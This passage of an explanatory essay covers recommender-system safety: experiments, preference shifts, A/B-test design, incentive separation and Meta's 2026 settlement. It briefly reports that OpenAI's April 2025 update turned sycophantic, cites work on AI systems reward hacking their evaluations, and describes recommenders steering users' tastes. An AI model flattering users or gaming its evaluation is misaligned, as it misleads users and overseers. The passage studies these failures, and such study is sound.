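where Δ is a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 0.4, m is 0.1 and Δ is 0.05. Routine data with an ω of 0.1 would move the estimate by 0.03, which is too little to trigger a change. Campaign data with an ω of 0.5 would move it by 0.15, so the platform would raise the share to 0.25. The fit improves from 0.91 to about 0.98 and stays there when the campaign is over.

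### Tests of the explanation

Late-night use was still higher eight weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the increase would have faded sooner if the reminders had merely been a novelty or had persuaded people that late-night videos were worth staying up for. They also argue that novelty would have drawn people to the reminders themselves. Instead, the mix of videos in treated users' feeds changed. During the campaign week, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%, anime by 2.2% and celebrity entertainment by 1.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and current affairs by 1.8%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment.

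Advertising is a harder explanation to rule out, since a clip of a singer may make people want more of that singer. To test it, Luo and colleagues separated what the recommender offered from how users responded:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

With the reminders, users played a larger share of the videos the feed offered in almost every category, and the increase had no significant relationship with how closely a category was linked to celebrities. The reminders therefore don't seem to have worked as advertisements for celebrities, which should have made users keener mainly on celebrity-related categories. Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category. They also point out that live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, stayed the same, so the reminders probably didn't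 make users fonder of the platform in general.

This evidence favours the learning explanation but doesn't prove it. A non-significant result across 38 categories doesn't rule out a real relationship, and Luo and colleagues accept that advertising may have played some part. The share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of them, as their model predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

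The change in celebrity content was also small. Its share started at only 2%, so a 1.5% increase means about one extra celebrity video every eight days for someone who sees 400 videos a day. Even if the whole increase went to the users who received a reminder because of the boost, each would see less than one extra celebrity video a day. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the related categories and on better choices within categories.

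Staying up later could also be partly a cause of the change in people's feeds, rather than a result of it. If gaming and anime videos are especially popular at night, people who stay up later will see more of them, even if the recommender has learned nothing new. Staying up could then become a habit that outlasts the campaign, much as people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment kept using their phones less after the incentives had ended. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat existing viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed across 38 categories. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour of the night would test this more directly.

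The experiment doesn't show whether users were worse off, because Luo and colleagues measured use, not sleep or well-being. Some users may have found videos they liked better, but lost sleep is also plausible. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* found that heavy TikTok users spent an extra 221 minutes a week on their screens after adopting the app, with the biggest increase late at night. They also went to bed later and slept somewhat less.

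The reminder may have worked for some people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though the difference was only marginally significant. A reminder might help people who rarely stay up late while giving habitual night-time viewers another reason to keep watching.

### When recommendations change what people want

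In Luo and colleagues' explanation, users' tastes stay the same and the recommender discovers them, but recommendations can also change tastes. Facebook (2021) described a model in which users drift towards recommended items that already suit them, and the system adapts to their new preferences and recommends more of the same. The underlying paper, *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, notes that this narrowing of interests can increase engagement.

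*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics (2024)* adds harmful content to a model of this kind. The recommender never suggests a harmful item, but a user who ignores its suggestions may find one on her own. What she looks for depends on her preferences, which shift towards what she consumes. The recommender is meant to balance its click-through rate (the share of recommendations that users click) against the chance that users consume a harmful item.

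Penalising that chance would seem to be enough. But if preferences never changed, the penalty would make no difference to what the system recommends. Let c be the probability that the user clicks on the recommendation, h the probability that she finds something harmful when she doesn't, and w the weight of the penalty. The system maximises

c − w × (1 − c) × h

If h is fixed, this score rises with c for any value of w. The recommendation that gets the most clicks is also the safest, because a user who clicks on it doesn't look elsewhere.

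That reasoning can lead the system to make bad choices once users' preferences can change. Suppose a teenager's feed can show her either gym transformation or cooking videos. Neither is harmful, but months of gym videos would make her more likely to search for extreme diets.

| Recommendation | Chance of a click | Chance of harm now | Chance of harm after months of these videos |
|---|---|---|---|
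| Gym transformations | 60% | 4% | 12% |
| Cooking | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

At first, h is 10% for both. It rises to 30% after months of gym videos and falls to 5% after months of cooking videos. A system that uses only her current preferences will choose gym videos at any penalty, and a heavier penalty increases their lead. Updating its estimates doesn't help, because once h has reached 30%, switching to cooking videos would make her click less and search more, raising the immediate chance of harm from 12% to 15%. Gym videos therefore look safer each day, even though they made her searches more dangerous. A system that compared long-run outcomes would choose cooking videos if w was above about 1.05.

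Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite modelling work in which static penalties on problematic content fail, or even increase long-term harm, when users' preferences change. RankAid's penalty isn't static, but its formula doesn't account for how today's recommendations will affect what a user wants next month.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* judges a policy by the preferences it eventually produces. The paper establishes conditions under which a user's preferences settle at a stationary point, where they stop changing as long as the policy stays the same. Its algorithm calculates how a slight change in the recommendations would shift that point and how clicks and harm would change there. It then adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the balance between clicks and harm, and repeats the calculation. In a simulation of film recommendations that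 started from real data, the resulting policies balanced the two better than the alternatives did.

To use this method, a platform would need to know how its recommendations change people's tastes, and the simulation assumes a rule for this. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) states that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause undesirable preference shifts in practice. It proposes training a model on past interactions to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. The platform would compare the prediction with "safe shifts", such as the changes expected from random recommendations, and penalise large departures from them.

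In their simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this comparison than one that optimised only for the next click, which scored 40% worse than a recommender with the penalty. Another problem with optimising for a longer horizon is that it rewards the recommender for steering people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Engagement metrics would not reveal this steering, because they count a satisfied click the same way whether or not the system created the taste behind it.

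Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations only to approximate how people would change without a recommender. That natural change is a poor standard of safety for someone who is becoming ill. A girl with a developing eating disorder may drift towards fasting videos even if the feed does not push her towards them, and a system that tried to stay close to her natural path would not prevent this.

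### Is the retraining to blame?

One could reply that the sleep reminder itself gave people good advice, and that the problem was the platform using their reactions to train a model built to increase use. If the platform had kept those reactions out of the training data, the campaign might have been harmless or even useful.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to a change in the recommender, which supports most of this reply. In their model, however, celebrity videos also raise viewing before the recommender has learned anything, because they make the feed more appealing. The campaign-week figures may combine both effects. The platform could separate them by running the campaign with three groups: one without boosted reminders, one with reminders and ordinary training, and one with reminders whose data stay out of training. Comparing the second and third groups would show the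 effect of retraining, and comparing the third with the first would show whether the reminder itself helps people log off.

Such a test works only if the groups don't influence each other through a shared model. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in a large test that boosted recent content in some countries but not in others. Users in the control countries engaged more with the boosted content when their country's viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries. In the sleep-reminder experiment, shared training would probably have made the measured effect too small, because control users would have received some of the same changes to their recommendations.

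Deciding which data to exclude is also difficult. If the platform discards only a user's reaction to the reminder, the recommender still learns from the forty videos she watches afterwards. If it discards everything she does for the next two months, her recommendations stop keeping up with her interests. Brennan and colleagues warn that algorithms often perform worse with less training data, and that this may affect the two groups unequally when one is much smaller, as with the 10% and 90% in the sleep-reminder experiment. A platform can reduce this imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

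A gentler option is to give the data less weight instead of discarding them. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests (2023)* proposes a second model that estimates how likely each data point is to come from each test group, so that training can weight it accordingly. Treated users were about eight times as likely as control users to receive a sleep reminder, so a training run meant to reflect the ordinary feed might count each of their reactions as roughly an eighth of a normal one. Brennan and colleagues note that these probabilities can be hard to estimate in practice. Even separating the data completely would not fully isolate the groups. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing (2025)* gives the example of users who engage with posts because friends in the other group have liked them.

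Excluding data from training suits a reminder, but it can defeat a measure meant to change what someone watches. Suppose a recommender has learned that a woman with an eating disorder finishes 40% of the fasting videos it shows her. The platform hides such videos for a month, during which she watches a lot of music. If the platform leaves that month out of the training data, the recommender keeps its old estimate and offers her fasting videos again on the day the protection ends. If the platform includes the month, the recommender can learn about the music, but it has no new evidence about fasting videos because it showed her none. In either case, the platform would have to reset the estimate for fasting videos, or keep hiding them until it had another reason to think she was better.

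### Measuring after the campaign ends

A holdout is a group of users who don't receive a change, so that a company can measure its long-term effects. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to discuss when short tests are good enough. They largely agreed that the long-term effect of a change usually has the same sign as the short-term effect. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

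Unfortunately for user safety, changes to content quality are among the exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues list the Facebook and YouTube cases in which early losses turned into gains, and another in which Facebook began to send users only the notifications it judged relevant. Those users spent less time on the app at first but more after a year.

Late-night use was already higher in the first week of the sleep reminder, so this was not a reversal of this kind. A short test would have shown the increase if somebody had checked that measure, but it would not have shown that the increase outlasted the campaign. A company that saw the increase might have ended the campaign and assumed that the problem had ended too.

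The experts also said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half of its eventual size. If the effect approaches its final level at a steady proportional rate, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, a two-week test about 28%, and a three-month test nearly 90%.

Long holdouts are expensive, and few companies run many of them. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments (2023)* mentions that WeChat Search ran only two long-term experiments on single changes during the period it covers, because of the high costs. The recommender also keeps changing during a long test, so the result reflects a series of systems. Sigerson and colleagues add that separating the training data during a test can make the test differ from the product after launch. If a company keeps reminder data out of training while it tests the reminder,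 the results won't predict what happens after launch unless it keeps those data out then too.

Some protections are too important to withhold for a year. A company could reasonably withhold sleep reminders from a comparison group, but not a hotline number that appears when someone writes about suicide. It could still compare two wordings of the hotline message and follow the users who see each one.

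What a company measures matters as much as how long it waits. Seven weeks after the sleep campaign, the difference in total use was no longer significant, but late-night use was still 4% higher. A team that tracked only total use would have concluded that the effect was over while some users were still staying up later. The team would also need to track the mix of videos the recommender was showing, since a change there could be the first sign that it had learned something unintended from the campaign.

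## Separating data, models and authority

The sleep reminders probably backfired because the system that showed them also learned from viewers' reactions how to keep them watching. A company can reduce this risk by separating safety from engagement in its data, models and decision-making authority, and each separation prevents a different failure.

Separating data means not using safety signals to raise engagement. Suppose a crisis detector marks a woman as likely to have an eating disorder. If the company passes that mark to its engagement model, the model can better predict that she will finish fasting videos, and a feed ranked by predicted viewing will show her more of them. Withholding the mark keeps the company's safety work from helping the feed exploit her. OpenAI similarly stores ChatGPT's safety summaries apart from the memory it uses for personalisation. The protection is incomplete,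 because an engagement model may infer much the same thing from what she watches and when.

Separating models means training a detector on its own labels, such as clinicians' judgements, and letting it override the main system. This prevents a very engaging item from outscoring its safety penalty, as item A did in the RankAid example. It also keeps a team that wants more sessions from tuning the detector until it flags nobody. X's filter for spam and gore is a simple example because it can remove a post regardless of its score. The override matters as much as the labels. Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages but that the conversations continued.

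Separating authority means that people whose pay doesn't depend on growth can stop a change, such as a new ranking formula or chatbot version. It prevents a company from finding a problem and launching anyway. Keeping data and models separate also depends on it, because a product team with full control could reconnect the data or switch off the override.

### Incentives and work that is hard to measure

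The economic case for separate authority is older than social media. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that many jobs combine several tasks, and that a strong incentive on an easily measured task draws effort away from the others. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) repeats their example of a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The school may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better.

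*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) sets out the usual form of the model, in which workers maximise their expected pay minus the private cost of their effort. The employer can't see the effort, only a noisy signal of it.

A product team has ten working days to divide between growth, g, and safety, s. Its members take pride in both, so without a bonus they would spend five days on each, and they dislike an uneven split more the further it goes. The company measures growth perfectly, can't measure safety at all, and pays a bonus of b for each day's worth of growth. The team chooses g to maximise

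b × g − ½ × (g − 5)²

The solution is g = 5 + b, which leaves 5 − b days for safety. Suppose also that the value to the company is g × s, so either kind of work is worth little without the other.

| Bonus (b) | Days on growth | Days on safety | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best bonus is zero, even though a company can reward growth work accurately. This result assumes that total time is fixed, so a bonus can't make anyone work harder. If it could, a small bonus might be worth the money. The result also depends on how growth and safety combine. If they were simply added together, every row would be worth 10 and the bonus would do no damage.

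An obvious remedy is to pay for safety too. With a second bonus for safety, the team spends 5 days plus the difference between the two bonuses on growth, so equal bonuses restore the even split. But the company would need a safety measure that deserves a large bonus. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) gives the standard formula for the best rate of pay on a single measured task:

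best rate = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure. If r and c are both 1, a measure with an error variance of 0.25 justifies a rate of 0.8. With a variance of 9, the best rate is only 0.1, because a larger bonus would mostly reward luck. A company can measure growth on millions of users every day, whereas acute crises are so rare that even an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people may struggle to detect a change. An easier measure, such as the number of hotline referrals, would bring back Goodhart's law, since a team could raise it by showing the number to everyone.

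The company can instead weaken the growth bonus or give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favours putting easily measured work and hard-to-measure work in separate jobs. The growth bonus then gives no one a reason to neglect safety work, because a separate team does that work on a fixed salary.

The argument applies to software as well as staff. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* points out that a designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room. Rewarding only the part that is easy to measure can make the other part worse, so it may sometimes be best to leave out a reward that would be easy to include. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on the 1991 result to explain why AI systems exploit gaps in how people evaluate them.

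A recommender doesn't get tired, but its feed has limited space, so showing one post keeps out another. A recommender also has no professional pride. Without the pride term in the example, any bonus above zero sends all ten days to growth. Engineers who leave safety out of a recommender's objective therefore can't count on the goodwill that keeps a human team doing underpaid safety work.

### The case for one shared objective

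Some practitioners draw the opposite conclusion. The blog post *What if Recommendation Algorithms Like Facebook's Grappled Directly with Bad Content?* (2021) is by an engineer who began working on recommenders in 1997 and has worked at or with Google, Amazon and Pinterest, but never at Facebook. He describes companies where one team tries to raise engagement and another tries to reduce posts that break the rules, sometimes with separate goals, models and even infrastructure. Because growth brings in users and money, the engagement team can ignore the other team. He says he has seen this happen without anyone meaning harm.

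Separation can also deprive the recommender of examples it needs. Engineers may remove bad posts from the training data to avoid recommending them. The model then never learns that some of the most engaging material is also the most likely to break the rules, and it will promote the next such post until a moderator catches it.

The engineer suggested keeping all the data and training one model with +1 for a post that someone engaged with and −10 for a post that moderators later removed. Suppose an angry post has a 30% chance of engagement and a 4% chance of removal, and a holiday photo has chances of 15% and 0.1%. The angry post scores 0.30 − 0.40, or −0.10, and the photo scores 0.15 − 0.01, or 0.14. A growth team that wants a higher total has to look for posts that are both engaging and acceptable, because removed posts lower its own total. The engineer admitted that such a model might recommend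 only bland posts and lose a lot of engagement, and he knew of no public test of the idea.

This is a good argument against a safety team that works in isolation, but the shared score still needs oversight from outside the growth team. The −10 penalty depends on what moderators remove. If they become half as strict, the angry post's chance of removal falls to 2% and its score rises to 0.10, though the post is just as harmful. Halving the penalty to −5 has the same effect. A growth team that controls either the moderation rules or the weight can therefore meet its target without improving anything. And a post about extreme dieting that breaks no rule already receives no penalty.

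### Facebook and OpenAI

Facebook's history supports the engineer's complaint. One of its researchers warned in 2016 about extremism in German political groups, and The Wall Street Journal reported four years later that executives had shut down efforts to make the site less divisive. The states that sued Meta over harm to minors also relied heavily on the company's own research and messages. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, said in its statement *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that this evidence showed the company understood the risks of its designs. If so, Meta had staff who could find the problem but none who could make the company act on it.

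Facebook's 2020 test of demoting posts that users considered bad for the world shows that separation can fail when a company decides what to deploy. Facebook had a separate model that reduced objectionable posts, but it approved only the weaker version that didn't reduce sessions. Merging the two goals into one score might not have changed the outcome, because somebody would still have had to decide how many sessions a less harmful feed was worth.

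Neither a shared objective nor a separate team stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. The combined reward signals pushed the model towards flattery. According to The New York Times, the team that had noticed the sycophancy warned against the version called HH, but it had no veto and management overruled it.

Anthropic's work on relationship advice is more hopeful. The company trained a model on grades that didn't depend on user approval, and sycophancy fell by about half, though other changes may have contributed. Because this separate standard shaped the model before release, nobody had to defend the standard against a favourable A/B test.

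These cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and companies' own accounts of their mistakes. A safety team that stops a bad launch seldom makes the news, so the cases can't show how often safety teams fail. They do suggest that safety staff lacked the power to act more than they lacked knowledge, which is a reason to give them a veto rather than merge their team into the growth team.

But a veto creates its own incentive problem. If the company rewards reviewers only for preventing harm, they gain nothing from a useful product and have reason to block anything doubtful. In the ten-day example, a bonus of 3 for safety and none for growth leaves two days for growth, and the value falls to 16, the same as with the opposite bonus. An overcautious chatbot can drive away people who need to talk. Reviewers on a fixed salary, with no reward for each launch they block, would have less reason to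 block too much or too little.

### Meta's consent judgment

Authority can also sit outside the company. On 18 August 2026, a trial began in Oakland, California, over claims by US states that Meta had built features that induced compulsive use in minors, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that Chief District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day.

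The judge's signature turned the settlement into a consent judgment, which a court can enforce. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) contrasts this with company policy, which Meta could change at any time. Meta will also pay the states up to about $17 billion over ten years, and a separate settlement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion.

The main product changes apply to users under 18. The table combines details from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), EPIC, and Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026).

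| Measure | Setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours, Facebook and Instagram combined | A parent |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| Notifications in school hours | Muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | A parent |
| Numbers of likes and reactions | Hidden | A parent |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Banned | Nobody |
| Non-personalised feed | Available as an option | The teenager or a parent |

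The right-hand column shows how far the judgment separates authority. Under the daily limit, a parent, who earns nothing from advertising, decides whether to allow another half-hour, rather than a growth team at Meta or a teenager in the middle of a session. Parents can still give in, and some teenagers have no parent who takes an interest in their settings. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that several of the changes seemed quite reasonable in isolation, but that they involve a trade-off for teenagers who need flexibility.

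The non-personalised feed is much weaker because it is optional. It shows only posts from accounts the teenager follows, in chronological order. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that it covers the home feed, the short-video feed (Reels), or both. A supervising parent can make it the default, but users who have chosen it can still open the algorithmic feed. The option was live by 4 December, only for teenagers in the United States, according to Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*.

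Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called this part of the settlement "a major missed opportunity". She told Jackson that few users change their default settings and that people tend to dislike chronological feeds, which may not serve their safety or autonomy. The 2020 election experiment supports her doubts, since Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts but showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed would also do little for a girl who already follows thirty dieting accounts, since she would see everything they post. Rosenblat would have preferred to let users build their own recommendations from topics and people they explicitly choose.

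### Children's data and the age detector

The judgment separates data most clearly for children under 13, whom Meta has to identify and remove. Meta needs examples of their behaviour to train a detector, but the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of such data without a parent's consent. According to ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, the states promise in the agreement not to sue Meta under that law over children's data that it keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes under-13 users. The promise doesn't cover data that Meta uses for advertising, marketing or "algorithmic optimization".

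Meta can therefore use a record of a ten-year-old's evening on Instagram to train the age detector without fear of such a suit, but it loses that protection if it also uses the record to improve the feed. The promise covers future claims as well as past ones, so Meta has a good deal to lose by mixing the two purposes. But somebody would have to notice the mixing, and a set of records looks the same whichever model it trains. An outsider would have to trace the copies through Meta's systems.

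This restriction doesn't extend to users aged 13 to 17. EPIC objects that Meta may continue using behavioural data to learn how to keep people on its apps. The group would prefer that platforms, by default, shape the feeds of users of all ages only from preferences they have expressed, with engagement-driven ranking available to adults who ask for it. This rule would separate data much more thoroughly, but it would not stop someone with an eating disorder from asking for posts about fasting.

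The age detector also shows why it matters who controls a safety model. The protections apply to users who are 13 to 17 or who Meta predicts are in that age range. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), a statement by another advocacy group, points out that Meta builds and runs these systems and has a commercial interest in their results. A 15-year-old whom the detector classifies as an adult has no daily limit. Restricting a user reduces time spent whether that user is a teenager or a misclassified adult, so a team that measured only time spent would tune the detector to classify fewer users as teenagers. The agreement requires yearly independent audits of the age checks, which could expose this if the auditors test for missed teenagers rather than only confirming that the system is running.

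### What the auditor can do

Meta must also let an independent auditor check its compliance for five years. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices choose the auditor together. The auditor gets access to the staff, systems, raw data and internal documents needed to check whether Meta is carrying out the agreed changes, and can report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor identifies, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

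The auditor has more power than an employee who warns her managers and hears nothing more, because it can take a problem to officials who don't work for Meta and are backed by a judge. But its job is to check promised features, not to approve changes to the product. If Meta tested a new ranking formula that made teenagers' feeds more compulsive but stayed within every agreed limit, the auditor might see the documents and still be unable to stop the launch. It might have some basis for objecting, since Meta has also promised to maintain, review and improve its existing measures on harmful content for teenagers.

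The audits also end too soon. Calvert notes that Meta's obligations last ten years, so the states will have to check on the company without audits for roughly half of that time. Meta can also reject any candidate for auditor, and a firm that hopes for more work from large technology companies may be reluctant to challenge Meta.

### Features and the engine

Critics' broadest objection is that the judgment leaves Meta's reasons for maximising engagement intact. The Center for Digital Democracy says the judgment reaches "the features of Meta's platforms but not the engine that drives them", because Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers. The Center estimates that the payments amount to about ten days of Meta's profit a year. Even a much larger sum would have a limited effect if Meta owed it regardless of what it did next, because a fixed payment doesn't change which version of a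 feed earns more. A charge for each hour that a teenager spent on the apps at night would change that.

New Mexico had won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta earlier in August, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considered the wider settlement weaker than his state's terms, according to Fortune (2026).

The settlement's defenders can answer that a daily limit can change what an objective rewards without changing the objective itself. Suppose a calm version of Instagram would keep a teenager on the app for 100 minutes a day and a more compulsive version would keep her on it for 180. With no limit, the compulsive version gains Meta 80 minutes. With a two-hour limit it gains 20, and with a one-hour limit it gains nothing. Meta's engineers could keep the same formula and the same A/B tests, but they would have much less reason to choose the compulsive version. The night block works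 similarly, since no ranking rule can increase viewing at 3 a.m. by someone who can't open the app.

Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media defended the settlement in more general terms and with reservations. She told Jackson that it wasn't perfect but included many protections her organisation had fought for, such as time limits, safe defaults and at least some independent oversight. She would still have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew.

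Time limits change Meta's incentives most for the heaviest users. A teenager who would spend 30 minutes on the calm version and 55 on the compulsive one never reaches either limit, so Meta gains the same 25 minutes as before. Time limits also don't restrict what teenagers watch, so two hours of fasting videos would be within the rules. If Meta can't get more minutes, it may try to earn more from each one, for instance by showing more advertisements. Limits on hours therefore suit harms that come from the amount of use, such as lost sleep. To deal with harmful material or a teenager in crisis, Meta still needs models with their own labels and people who can insist on using them.

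Nobody has yet measured how the changes affect teenagers' health. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said they would reduce the risk of harm within months, but the first arrived only in December 2026, and others will follow in 2027. The closest evidence is the *Digital Addiction* experiment, in which a tool for limiting screen time substantially reduced use. But the participants were adults who set their own limits, and teenagers may try harder to get around limits someone else sets.

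She may also open another app. Meta states in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app "simply move to another", and it calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta has an interest in saying so, since it would lose young users to rivals that did not adopt them. But in the 2020 election experiment, people who lost Instagram's algorithm similarly spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

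The agreement is designed to bring in TikTok and YouTube. If both accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta is also holding back about $5.3 billion, which it will pay only if TikTok and Google, YouTube's owner, introduce comparable time limits, night blocks and age checks and each contribute a similar sum. Calvert suggests that the two companies might accept to avoid being sued themselves. Meta avoided a constitutional question by agreeing to the rules. If the other two refuse, the states may find it hard to impose the same rules by law, because critics argue that laws requiring some of them would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

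## Evaluating safety apart from engagement

People who can stop a launch need evidence that a new version does harm. An A/B test that measures whether users return more often seldom provides that evidence, because serious harm is much rarer than app visits.

### How large an experiment has to be

Companies commonly test at the 5% level, so that a change with no effect looks significant only one time in twenty. They also aim for 80% power, so that a real effect of the expected size shows up four times in five. If p₁ is the share of the control group who do something and p₂ is the share of the test group, each group needs about

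n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users, where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for those two standards.

Suppose a new version raises the share of users who return each day from 50% to 51%. The company needs about 39,000 users per group to detect this increase. Suppose the same version also raises the rate of a rare harm from 1 to 1.2 users per 100,000. The company needs about 43 million users per group to detect that increase.

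A test with only 39,000 users in each group would produce, on average, 0.4 cases of harm in the control group and 0.5 in the test group. Finding no cases would not be reassuring, because if none of n people is harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is nearly eight times the usual rate. Yet on a product with a billion users, the 20% rise would mean 2,000 more people harmed.

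The test needs this many users to produce enough cases of harm. Among the 86 million people in the two large groups, about 950 would come to harm, roughly 430 with the old version and 520 with the new one. A researcher who could identify those 950 and find out which version each had used would not need to follow the others.

A company often can't identify users who have been harmed. Harm may appear months after a two-week test has ended, and it usually happens outside the product. A hospital admission doesn't appear in the logs, and a user who has died looks the same there as one who has stopped using the app.

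### Measures that can stand in for rare harm

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen, even if it improves the main metric. For a chatbot, it could be the share of users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, which OpenAI put at 0.15% a week. Another is the share who show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, also 0.15% according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. These signs are far more common than deaths or hospital admissions. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% takes about 287,000 users per group.

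That figure assumes a perfect detector. A detector that catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would show a rise from 1.13% to 1.16%, and the test would need about 2.5 million users per group. Improving the detector therefore also lets experiments detect the same change with fewer users.

The company has to decide in advance what to do about unclear results. If it blocks a launch only when the guardrail metric gets significantly worse, almost every launch will pass a small test. It could instead require evidence that any worsening is smaller than a set limit, such as 10%. An unclear result then counts against the launch, which gives the product team a reason to run a larger test. Even so, a guardrail metric can improve for a bad reason. If a new version is so cold that people stop confiding in it, fewer conversations will show signs of suicidal planning.

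Reporting results separately for heavy users can reveal harm that the average hides. Suppose 0.15% of users have a flagged conversation each week, and the heaviest 5% of users make up half of those flagged. The weekly rate among heavy users is then 1.5%. If a new version raises that rate by a fifth and doesn't affect anyone else, the overall rate rises only to 0.165%. Detecting that overall increase takes about 1.1 million users per group. Detecting the increase among heavy users alone takes about 28,000 heavy users per group, the number expected in a random sample of about 570,000 users.

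The company must identify the heavy users from their behaviour before the test, because the new version may turn people into heavy users. It also has to limit how many groups it examines. If it checks twenty independent groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The same method would work for people with signs of an eating disorder, but identifying them requires sensitive data that the company should keep out of its engagement models.

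Long holdouts can catch harm that builds slowly over many launches. If a company with a billion users withheld a year's changes from 10 million of them, it could detect a rise of about 28% in a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users, provided it could count the cases. The comparison wouldn't show which change was responsible, and it couldn't cover new crisis protections because the holdout group would need them too.

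Surveys can cover things that logs don't, such as how well people slept or whether they saw their friends. But people in serious trouble may be less likely to answer. If 2% of users are in distress and they answer half as often as everyone else, only about 1% of responses will come from them. Comparing two versions is still useful if people in distress answer equally often in both groups, but they may not if one version makes them withdraw.

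Experts can judge whether a reply was good for the person who received it, regardless of what that person thought of it. But they need a way to find the relevant conversations, because a random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two with signs of suicidal planning. If the experts read only conversations that a detector has flagged, they will never see the cases it misses, so they should also sample conversations that scored just below its threshold.

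To learn whether people came to harm, researchers have to follow them outside the product. They would expect only one case of the rare harm among 100,000 volunteers who shared their medical records, so starting with the cases would be more efficient. Hospitals could ask patients who had been through a crisis for permission to check which version of a product they had used. If the company had assigned versions at random and kept the records, about 950 such patients would be enough to detect the 20% rise. Patients who agreed might differ from those who refused, but this would distort the comparison only if the version they had used affected their willingness to take part.

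### OpenAI's tests after the GPT-4o rollback

Most of these methods need many users or a lot of time. Before a launch, a company can instead test how the chatbot responds to difficult prompts, which takes neither.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. It would accept imperfect measurements or testers' impressions as grounds for blocking a launch. Under that rule, the testers who felt something was "slightly off" might have been able to stop the update.

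OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes two sets of test prompts that the company introduced in October 2025. A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. One set tests for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. According to The Decoder, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies from 50% to 97% on the first set and from 27% to 92% on the second. In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added both sets to its regular pre-launch safety review.

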